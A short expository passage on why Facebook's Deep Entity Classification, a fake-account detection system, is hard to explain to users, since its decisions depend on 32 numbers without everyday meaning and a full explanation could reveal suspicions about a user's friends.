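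Deep Entity Classification is much harder to explain, because its final decision depends on 32 numbers that have no everyday meaning. Facebook could trace a decision back to an understandable fact, for example that most of a user's friends have very new accounts. But the user can do little about that, and if the real reason is that Facebook suspects some of the friends, a full explanation would reveal that.
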